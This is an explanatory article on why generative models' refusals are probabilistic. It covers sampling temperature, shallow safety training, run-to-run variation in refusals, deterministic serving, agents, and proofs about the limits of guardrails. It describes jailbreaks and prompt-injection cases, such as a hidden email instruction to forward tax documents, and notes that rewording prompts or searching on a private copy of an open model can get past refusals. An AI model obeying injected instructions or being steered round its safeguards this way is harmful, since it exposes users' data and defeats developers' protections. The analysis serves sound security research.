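# Probabilistic outputs of generative AI models and the lack of behavioural guarantees under attack

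## How a generative model produces its output, and what a guarantee would be

A generative AI model is a program trained on a large collection of examples to produce text, images, code or other content. Large language models, the best-known kind, power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also power agents, which are systems in which the model's output triggers actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Developers prohibit certain outputs, such as instructions for making weapons, and train their models to refuse requests for them. The models mostly do refuse. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and training usually makes a prohibited continuation unlikely rather than impossible, so someone may still obtain it by repeating or rewording the request.

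Engineers can prove that a particular failure cannot happen in some conventional software, but nobody has such a proof for the general behaviour of a large language model under attack. The available evidence consists of repeated trials, theorems, test statistics and incident records, which support claims of very different strength.

### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed, usually at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (in the technical literature, a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, at temperature T:

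P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Temperature controls how far the choice of the next token departs from the most likely one. The name comes from physics, where the same parameter controls the randomness of a system in the Boltzmann distribution (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token.

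The decoder then picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe this as a lookup in which the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The chosen token is added to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the response ends. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), deployed models use this kind of sampling by default. The main alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the top-scoring token. "Temperature zero" normally means greedy decoding, because the temperature formula cannot divide by zero.

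Suppose a user asks for something forbidden, and the first token of the model's reply can be only one of two. The token that begins a refusal has a score of 4, and the token that begins compliance has a score of 0.

| Temperature | Refusal opens | Compliance opens | Compliance, about one run in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1.5 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 15 |

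The scores are the same in every row. Changing one setting, which many services let the customer choose, shifts the probability of compliance by a factor of nearly 200.

In an agent, the token may begin an action instead of a sentence. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that chooses whether to look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. With the scores used in their example, the agent denies the request in 0.1% of runs at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2.

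The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length, even for harmless answers. A 200-token answer in which every token had a 90% chance has a probability of about seven in ten billion. It is therefore usually more useful to calculate the total probability of all the texts that would count as forbidden, which can be large even though each text's probability is tiny. In the earlier example at temperature 1, the compliant opening has a probability of 0.018. If it leads to forbidden content nine times in ten, and a refusing opening does so once in a thousand, the total is 0.018 × 0.9 + 0.982 × 0.001, or about 1.7%. Nearly all of that total comes from responses that begin with the compliant opening.

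Many decoders make an exception to the rule that every token keeps some probability. They truncate, setting the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, say 95%. In the example at temperature 1, the refusing token reaches 95% alone, so the decoder discards the compliant token and the response cannot open with compliance. At temperature 1.5, the refusing token has only 93.5%, so the compliant token stays in. Truncation can therefore produce a true zero, but only for that particular prompt. Rewording the request changes the scores and may bring the discarded token back.

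### Why training leaves forbidden responses possible

Softmax computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so lowering a token's score lowers its probability without bringing it to zero.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, also favours models that give every token at least a little probability. The model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that this penalty goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. They describe the resulting model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small, nearly uniform component over the whole vocabulary. They call this description idealised,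 but it explains why sampling without truncation sometimes produces nonsense.

Developers then train the model on human or automated judgements of which responses are better. A standard form of this training maximises a reward for good responses while charging the model for drifting from its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to that problem. For a prompt x and a response y, the best achievable model has

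π(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, β sets the charge for drifting, and Z(x) rescales everything to add up to one. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a positive number. Say the reference model complies with a forbidden request 20% of the time, refusal earns 3 more units of reward than compliance, and β is 0.5. The odds of compliance then fall by a factor of e⁶, about 400, and its probability drops to 0.06%. If the reward gap doubles, the probability is about 1.5 in a million. Only an infinite penalty, or a reference model that already gave the response zero, would finish the job. Real training runs merely approximate this optimum, and they may do worse than it on responses that seldom come up.

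Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma models with and without safety training, token by token, on 330 harmful requests. The two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens of the response, which strongly affect what follows. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Training could therefore get most of its effect by promoting a stock opening. Qi and colleagues suggest that it went little further because reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself generates. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, harmful responses rarely appear, so training has few chances to penalise them.

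Those models are old now, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as established that safety training in current models acts almost entirely on the opening tokens. Newer methods aim to affect later tokens too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for models that write out their reasoning before answering, produced a change that persisted through the response on safety-related prompts and stayed small on general ones. Such a change should make a model more likely to recover from a bad start, but it does not reduce small probabilities to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions about the model, any behaviour with a probability above zero has prompts that elicit it.

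### Random, unpredictable, unguaranteed

People often say that language models are unsafe because they are random. This runs together three properties that can come apart.

A system is *random* if the same input can give different outputs, *unpredictable* if nobody can foresee the output without running it, and *unguaranteed* if no proof about its behaviour covers all inputs.

Randomness is the easiest to remove. Hydari and Iqbal show that a sampled response is deterministic once the model, the text it receives, the software, the hardware behaviour and the seed are all fixed, so two separately loaded copies of a model will produce the same tokens. Greedy decoding removes random sampling, although the outputs of commercial services can still vary at temperature zero because of how their servers group requests.

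Whether a system is deterministic does not settle whether its output can be predicted or guaranteed. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits, is deterministic, but no one can tell what string a new file will give without computing it. A die is random, yet it is guaranteed never to show a seven. Similarly, a language model whose decoder permits only the tokens "yes" and "no" can output nothing else, though its answer may vary.

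The request in the earlier example had scores of 4 for refusal and 0 for compliance. At temperature zero the model always refuses it, so a tester who ran that prompt a million times would record no failures. If an attacker finds a wording that changes the scores to 1 for refusal and 2 for compliance, the model will comply in 73% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature zero. Removing the randomness makes this attack more reliable, and testing the original wording would not have revealed the problem.

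Testers also cannot try every wording. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but testers cannot leave them out, because gibberish can be an effective attack.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives two facts as reasons why AI systems may misbehave after passing their tests. Their behaviour on new inputs is hard to predict, even when the inputs closely resemble the training data, and many models answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. These facts call for different remedies. A fixed seed or greedy decoding removes much of the variation between runs, but behaviour on new inputs remains hard to predict. Rescorla notes that this problem gets worse when someone designs the inputs to provoke a failure.

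### Who attacks, and who decides that an attack has worked

Two kinds of attack recur throughout the research. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer's policy forbids. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise unread mail. One message contains text telling the assistant to forward tax documents to a stranger. If the assistant acts on it, the stranger receives the documents even though the user did nothing unusual.

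The terms are not quite settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also uses the term *direct* prompt injection, for cases where the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions, and calls the hidden-text version *indirect*. The important distinction is the kind of access an attacker needs. A jailbreaker must be able to query the model, while an attacker using indirect injection only needs to control something the model will read, and may never use the system.

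Developers use guardrails against both: trained refusals, and separate filters or classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Filters work best when attacks share a recognisable form. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible pretexts and leaves no telltale phrase to search for.

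Any figure for how often attacks succeed depends on a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. A lenient judge misses answers that would help a wrongdoer, while a strict one counts answers that sound sinister but contain nothing useful. Two studies with different judges may therefore report different rates for identical responses. NIST also describes automated testing in which the judge's verdicts serve as the reward for training an attacking model. The attacking model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

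An *adaptive attacker* is one who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. OpenAI describes adaptive human attackers as trying strategies, learning from the outcomes and keeping what works. NIST describes attackers' starting knowledge as ranging from full knowledge of the system, including the numbers that make up the model, to almost none. A fixed list of test prompts, however long, does not behave like an adaptive attacker, because later prompts do not change in response to the results of earlier ones.

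### Three strengths of assurance

Suppose a company wants to know whether its email assistant will leak documents to outsiders. Someone could offer it three quite different assurances.

A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that a stated failure cannot happen for any input in a stated class. The company might have such a guarantee if an ordinary program, separate from the model, checked the address on each outgoing message against a list and blocked messages to unlisted addresses, whatever text the model read or wrote. The proof would assume that the program was correct and that messages had no other route out. It would not cover what the assistant sent to addresses on the list.

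A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on a failure rate, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, the company might learn, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand messages drawn at random from last year's mail would cause a leak. This is useful for estimating the risk of accidental leaks in a similar year. It does not limit the chance that an attacker's message will cause a leak, because the attacker writes that message deliberately instead of drawing it at random from last year's mail.

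A *measured rate* is the failure rate seen in one test, and it applies only to that test's inputs and settings. "Three leaks in 500 trial messages" is a measured rate, and so is "none in 500". NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit, and that they describe a model at one moment, before new attack techniques or updates.

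Each of these is good evidence for the claim it makes. Readers go wrong when they mistake one for another, for example by treating a test with no failures as proof of safety, or a bound for ordinary users as a bound for attackers. The strongest kind of evidence is hard to obtain for prompt injection at the level of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

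### The comparison with conventional security

SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, exploits a similar weakness. Many websites build database commands, in a language called SQL, from text that visitors type into a form. If a site pastes that text straight into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have the database execute it. NIST likens prompt injection to this attack because in both, data and instructions arrive through one channel, so an attacker can pass off data as instructions.

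In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection. In the warning, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C accepts that the two look alike. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate's data becomes an instruction, as in SQL injection. The cure differs because a database treats commands and values as different things, and a parameterised query uses that distinction. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves marked slots for values, and the database never interprets what arrives in a slot as a command, whatever the visitor types. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it removes the underlying flaw.

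A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens, from which it computes the next token. It has no separate inputs for instructions and data. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give priority to instructions from certain sources. Both methods make attacks harder, but neither rules them out, because the markers are themselves tokens and the training only shifts probabilities. David C describes these methods as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may always be able to manipulate it into misusing its privileges. He therefore expects some risk to remain in any such system.

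NIST and the NCSC disagree less than they seem to. NIST describes the cause of the flaw, while David C asks whether SQL's remedy carries over. He has the stronger argument on that question for models as they now work, though he says only that it is "very possible" that no complete fix will come. SQL's remedy also took hold slowly. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, and became rare only after many data thefts had led to better defaults.

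Conventional programs are full of bugs, and many of those bugs are security holes. Rescorla claims only that their behaviour is largely predictable in normal use, because programmers write explicit rules. Programmers can also usually trace a failure to particular lines and correct them. In a generative model, no particular line produces a forbidden response. The same billions of numbers produce every response, forbidden or permitted, and training that suppresses a forbidden response under one wording may leave it obtainable under another.

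A method that involves probability can still offer a guarantee. Cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, relies on probability. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit key at random has one chance in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right, which engineers reasonably treat as zero. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, and one of its standard forms also includes a failure probability. NIST still describes differential privacy as an extremely strong definition of privacy, because it limits what any attacker can learn from the published result about any one record. The limit can be loose. One person's record may shift the odds of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the method's main parameter. The 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61, which permits a factor of roughly 300 million. Even so, the limit is explicit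 and holds whatever the attacker tries.

Cryptographers make a comparable claim when they argue that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, every attack using up to a given amount of computation has a negligible chance of success. The defender draws the secret key at random, and the attacker has to work against whatever key was drawn. With a language model, the attacker writes the prompt and so helps determine the distribution from which the response will come. The 1.8% in the worked example holds for one wording at one temperature, and no one has a bound that covers the other wordings an attacker might try.

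## Experiments that run the same prompt many times

The simplest way to learn how often a model gives a forbidden answer is to send it the same request many times and count. The answers should vary with random sampling. On most services, the way computers add numbers makes them vary even at temperature zero, where every run should give the same answer.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding each of the other two fours gives the same result, so the total is 1,000. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1,008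 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token. It usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a long sum among many small processors and then combine the partial totals. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that the split depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In their simplified example, a request that arrives alone leaves processors idle, so the GPU splits each sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there is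 enough work for every processor, so each computes whole sums in order, as a + b + c + d. These are the two orders from the three-digit example, and their results can differ in the last digits.

The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a model uses to generate text do not depend on the order in which a GPU's processors finish their work, which engineers had often blamed for the varying answers, and that a GPU multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. An individual user controls only one of those requests, so the answers that user gets can vary unpredictably with the rest of the traffic.

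A change in the last digits usually has no effect, because the top-scoring token stays on top, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these disturbances in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. If refusals follow the same pattern, batch effects will change responses to requests that a model is about equally likely to refuse or answer, and will seldom change responses to those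 it is almost certain to refuse.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but every later token depended on which one the model had written.

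### The price of identical answers

The remedy is *batch invariance*, which means that a request gets the same numerical result no matter how many other requests the server processes with it. Engineers achieve it by rewriting the GPU's basic programs, called kernels, so that they always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

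Batch-invariant kernels are slower because no single fixed order suits both a quiet server and a busy one. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is 61.5% longer than with the ordinary kernels. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. The two tests used different workloads, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

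Larger models can slow down much more. Zhao and colleagues tested three, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and found that batch-invariant kernels cut the text a server produced per second by up to 74%. Their own system keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size during text generation, so that the order of addition never changes. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant kernels did. The padding is wasteful when few requests are active, and they recommend the system for bulk work such as evaluations. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it with a slower deterministic process and redoes any tokens that fail the check. This lets a service reserve the extra work for requests that need it.

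All these methods work only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability only for a given model, hardware, software and division of the work among chips. A provider that replaces its GPUs may therefore find that some near-ties resolve differently, even if its service was fully repeatable before.

### Refusals that change between runs

Most changes in wording between runs do not change whether the model refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests in encoded form, reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next under greedy decoding, but the judge's verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes towards refusal and away from it nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores moved little. Overall scores can therefore stay stable even when the outcomes of individual requests change from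 run to run.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

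The next figures give the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs at the same temperature, which separates the effect of the seed from that of the temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

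Responses were less stable at temperature 1, but full compliance was also rarest there, at 3.0% of responses. This may be because high temperatures produce more incoherent text that does not engage with the request.

The headline range of 18% to 28% includes any request that got even one different label in 20 runs. A request that gets an unusual label in only 1% of runs has an 18% chance of showing at least one in 20 runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a request counts as unstable only when fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, the range falls to between 6.7% and 12.0%. Many of the changes also involve the middle label, partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label when there were three labels, and 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

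Unstable requests are most common where the policy itself is unclear. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable by the stricter standard, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The headline figure gives equal weight to requests to reproduce a song lyric and requests to explain how to break into a computer, though few people would consider them equally dangerous.

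Many safety tests run each request only once. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over repeated runs to see what such tests miss. They agreed 92.5% of the time when the responses came from all four temperatures. When the temperature was fixed, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly inflated because the single response also counts towards the majority. The majority label is also a strange standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies 3 times, the label is "refusal", and a single test that shows a refusal agrees with it, even though an attacker is interested in the three compliant responses.

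Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these. At least 9 of that model's 81 changing requests at temperature zero, or about one in nine, therefore reflect only the judge's inconsistency. The true number may be higher, because this check cannot detect errors where the texts differ. The same check on Llama found 1 case in 643. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the share of changing requests fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing the whole drop to judging errors, because the judges may disagree most about borderline responses.

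Checking by hand made a much bigger difference in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). The study kept the prompt and model fixed, used greedy decoding, and changed only how the server batched requests. In the first experiment, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of tests of ordinary ability. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

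A follow-up with 15 models found no general tendency for safety decisions to change more often than other answers. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The best predictor of a model's rate was how much its text varied with the batch, while the type of safety training made no detectable difference. Kadadekar also reran, on one machine, 55 tests from the first experiment that had seemed to change. With ordinary kernels 22 of them changed label, but with batch-invariant kernels none of the labels or text changed. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused those 22 changes, although it covers only three small models and one set of hardware and software.

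Part of the gap between Larsen's and Kadadekar's results comes from their methods. Larsen varied the seed and the temperature, could not avoid varying the batch, and looked for any difference among 20 responses. Kadadekar varied only the batch and removed false alarms by hand. Larsen's temperature-zero results of 5% to 12% are the closest comparison to Kadadekar's, but they still include judging errors and count any difference among five responses. The most likely explanation is that batching alone rarely changes a refusal, and that sampling at ordinary temperatures changes one much more often. However, Kadadekar relied on a single reviewer, and Larsen had no human check of the labels.

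Kadadekar's rate of 0.16% may still matter on a large service. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises most studies of repeated prompts for reporting how often answers vary without estimating how many incidents that would cause in real traffic. If the 0.16% rate applied to a million harmful requests, about 1,600 would get a different decision because of the batch. Not all of these would be failures, since 159 changes across the 15 models went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate experiment that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance, but 31 changes are too few to establish a general direction.

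Both researchers mostly tested small open models, without the separate filters that a commercial service may add. Larsen also used the harmful requests as written in their source collections, without the additions that attackers use to get past a refusal. The results therefore show how consistently a small model refuses plain requests, but not how often an attacker would succeed. Larger models may be more or less consistent. Five seeds per temperature are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. A response that occurs once in a hundred runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a set of five.

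### How small differences grow in an agent

When a chatbot writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", the difference is harmless, but a similar difference in an agent's output may change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model writes text token by token. In the outer loop, that text becomes an action, such as a search or a database query, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. In one of their examples, an agent's database query may select accounts marked "active" in one run and accounts marked "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are almost the same, but the agent then works with different data.

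A small chance of divergence at each step adds up over a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of diverging from an earlier run, two runs of 10 steps will differ about 10% of the time, and two runs of 100 steps about 63% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and many differences have no consequences, so these figures only illustrate why length matters.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on 500 programming tasks that require an agent to repair real software. They combined three models with two agent programs and ran each combination on the full set of tasks ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Each combination's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Temperature zero did not reduce this spread, but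 it did delay the point at which runs first differed. With one model, DeepSWE, two runs typically first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

In one case, two runs of the same model on the same task at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th token, one run began a plan to search for a particular component, and the other began a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

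The overall success rate does not show most of this variation, as with refusals. At its usual temperature and with one of the agent programs, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so for about 37% of the tasks the outcome depended on the run. Repeated attempts also helped at temperature zero, where Devstral-2, a larger model that the researchers used through its developer's commercial service, solved 35.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and about 60% at least once in five.

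These figures measure success at programming, and the figures for forbidden actions could be quite different. But the mechanism does not depend on whether the task is permitted, so someone who gives an agent the same forbidden task five times at temperature zero may well get five different attempts. A fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels would remove part of this variation, but not the part that comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a web page that changes between runs or an outside service that fails to respond.

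### The dispute over deterministic serving

The main argument for companies making these models deterministic is that it would help in investigating failures. Suppose a user reports that a model gave instructions for a weapon. If the service is deterministic and the company has kept the prompt, the seed and the model version, the company or an outside auditor can run the request again and see exactly what the user saw. On an ordinary service, a refusal on the second run could mean either that the report was false or that a near-tie had been resolved differently. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses deterministic execution with its V4 model for similar reasons.

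Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism as a general rule would make models look safer than they are. A test that uses greedy decoding produces one response per prompt. If the likeliest response is a refusal, the test records no risk, even if sampling would produce a forbidden answer one time in fifty. Users of a service that samples will eventually receive that answer, and someone who keeps asking will receive it sooner. Joshi and colleagues add that on a deterministic service, an attack that works once will work every time. They accept determinism for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything. Their reasoning deserves more weight than their measurements, because they describe the values in one results table as simulated.

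The objection is sound against a greedy test of a service that samples, but much weaker against batch invariance, which does not require greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues define the two separately, but their experiments use greedy decoding to represent what batch-invariant kernels offer. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request and works at temperatures above zero. A tester can therefore draw 1,000 responses to one prompt with 1,000 different seeds, find the rare failures among them, and reproduce any of those failures exactly, with slower inference as the only drawback.

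If the service itself uses greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a greedy test shows the only output each tested prompt will produce as long as the system stays the same. But this stops only an attacker who sends the same text again. Someone who rewords the request can still change the scores, as in the earlier example, and a wording that works will then work every time.

Small changes in wording can get a model to comply with a request it had refused. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, slightly altered prompts that the models had refused. More than 20% of the refusals failed for some kinds of text, such as ransom notes for extortion software, but none failed for working malicious programs in either model. Rewording therefore helps an attacker more against some refusals than others, though a small set of alterations cannot show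 that the refusals that held would survive a longer search.

Determinism can even make that search easier to use. If the model is open, an attacker can run a private copy with the same software and hardware settings, find a wording that works, and expect it to work on the real service at the first attempt if no separate filter stops it. Determinism also helps the developer, who can confirm that a correction blocks the reported wording by running it once on the updated model, although the next attacker can start from a slightly different wording.

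## Mathematical proofs about what guardrails cannot guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every wording an attacker might try, while testing can cover only some of them. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proved theorems about what guardrails cannot do. Most of these theorems apply more narrowly than they seem to, and one does not support the conclusion its author draws from it.

To prove that guardrails must fail, a theorem has to require that they let some permitted material through. Without that requirement, a guardrail that blocks everything would be a counterexample. It would be useless, but it would let nothing forbidden through.

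### An argument from Gödel

In May 2026 the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, and NIST publicised it in June. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model...*, Vassilev has shown that for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it.

The proof adapts a result in logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, if a machine can list the rules, leaves some true statements unprovable. Chaitin (1974) connected this to the complexity of a text, defined as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short program can print them. Most random strings have high complexity because a program that prints one more or less has to contain it.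 Chaitin proved that for every such set of rules there is a number c such that the rules cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity above c.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this to the set of prompts that a policy forbids. The set is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The paper represents the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the proof establishes the statement. The argument then concerns the statement that every program that outputs a prompt x is longer than n bits.

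There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. If n is a million, writing n down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the search program might take 50,000. So a program of 50,020 bits would print a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

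The argument proves a theorem about complexity, but it does not show that any of these prompts gets past a guardrail. A guardrail has to determine whether the policy forbids a prompt, which does not require knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev introduces the checker with the example of verifying that x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof switches to the statement about program length and never returns to the example.

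A guardrail can block every forbidden prompt even when the theorem applies. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and some of them have a complexity that no checker can establish. A word search still blocks them all. The proof itself relies on a如 guardrail of this kind, because its search program must recognise the forbidden prompts to go through those of each length, and a program that can recognise them can also catch them all.

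A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also a counterexample to the broad conclusion. It is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt defeats, and Vassilev's theorem does not require guardrails to let anything through.

Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. The theorem has two cases. In one, each forbidden prompt has a program of n bits or fewer that prints it. The statement about program length is then false for every forbidden prompt, and the checker correctly does not accept it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and this case has none.

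In the other case the original argument applies again, but it needs a value of n that is larger than the size of the search program and smaller than the complexity of some forbidden prompt. Such an n always exists if prompts can be any length, but may not if their length is limited. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, and eight bits per character, a prompt of a million tokens takes 32 million bits, and a program hardly longer than that can print it. If the policy forbids whatever an AI classifier with 8 billion 16-bit parameters blocks, the search program has to include that classifier, which takes 128 billion bits, so no value of n fits. If the policy is a short list of words, a suitable n does exist, but a word search still blocks every forbidden prompt.

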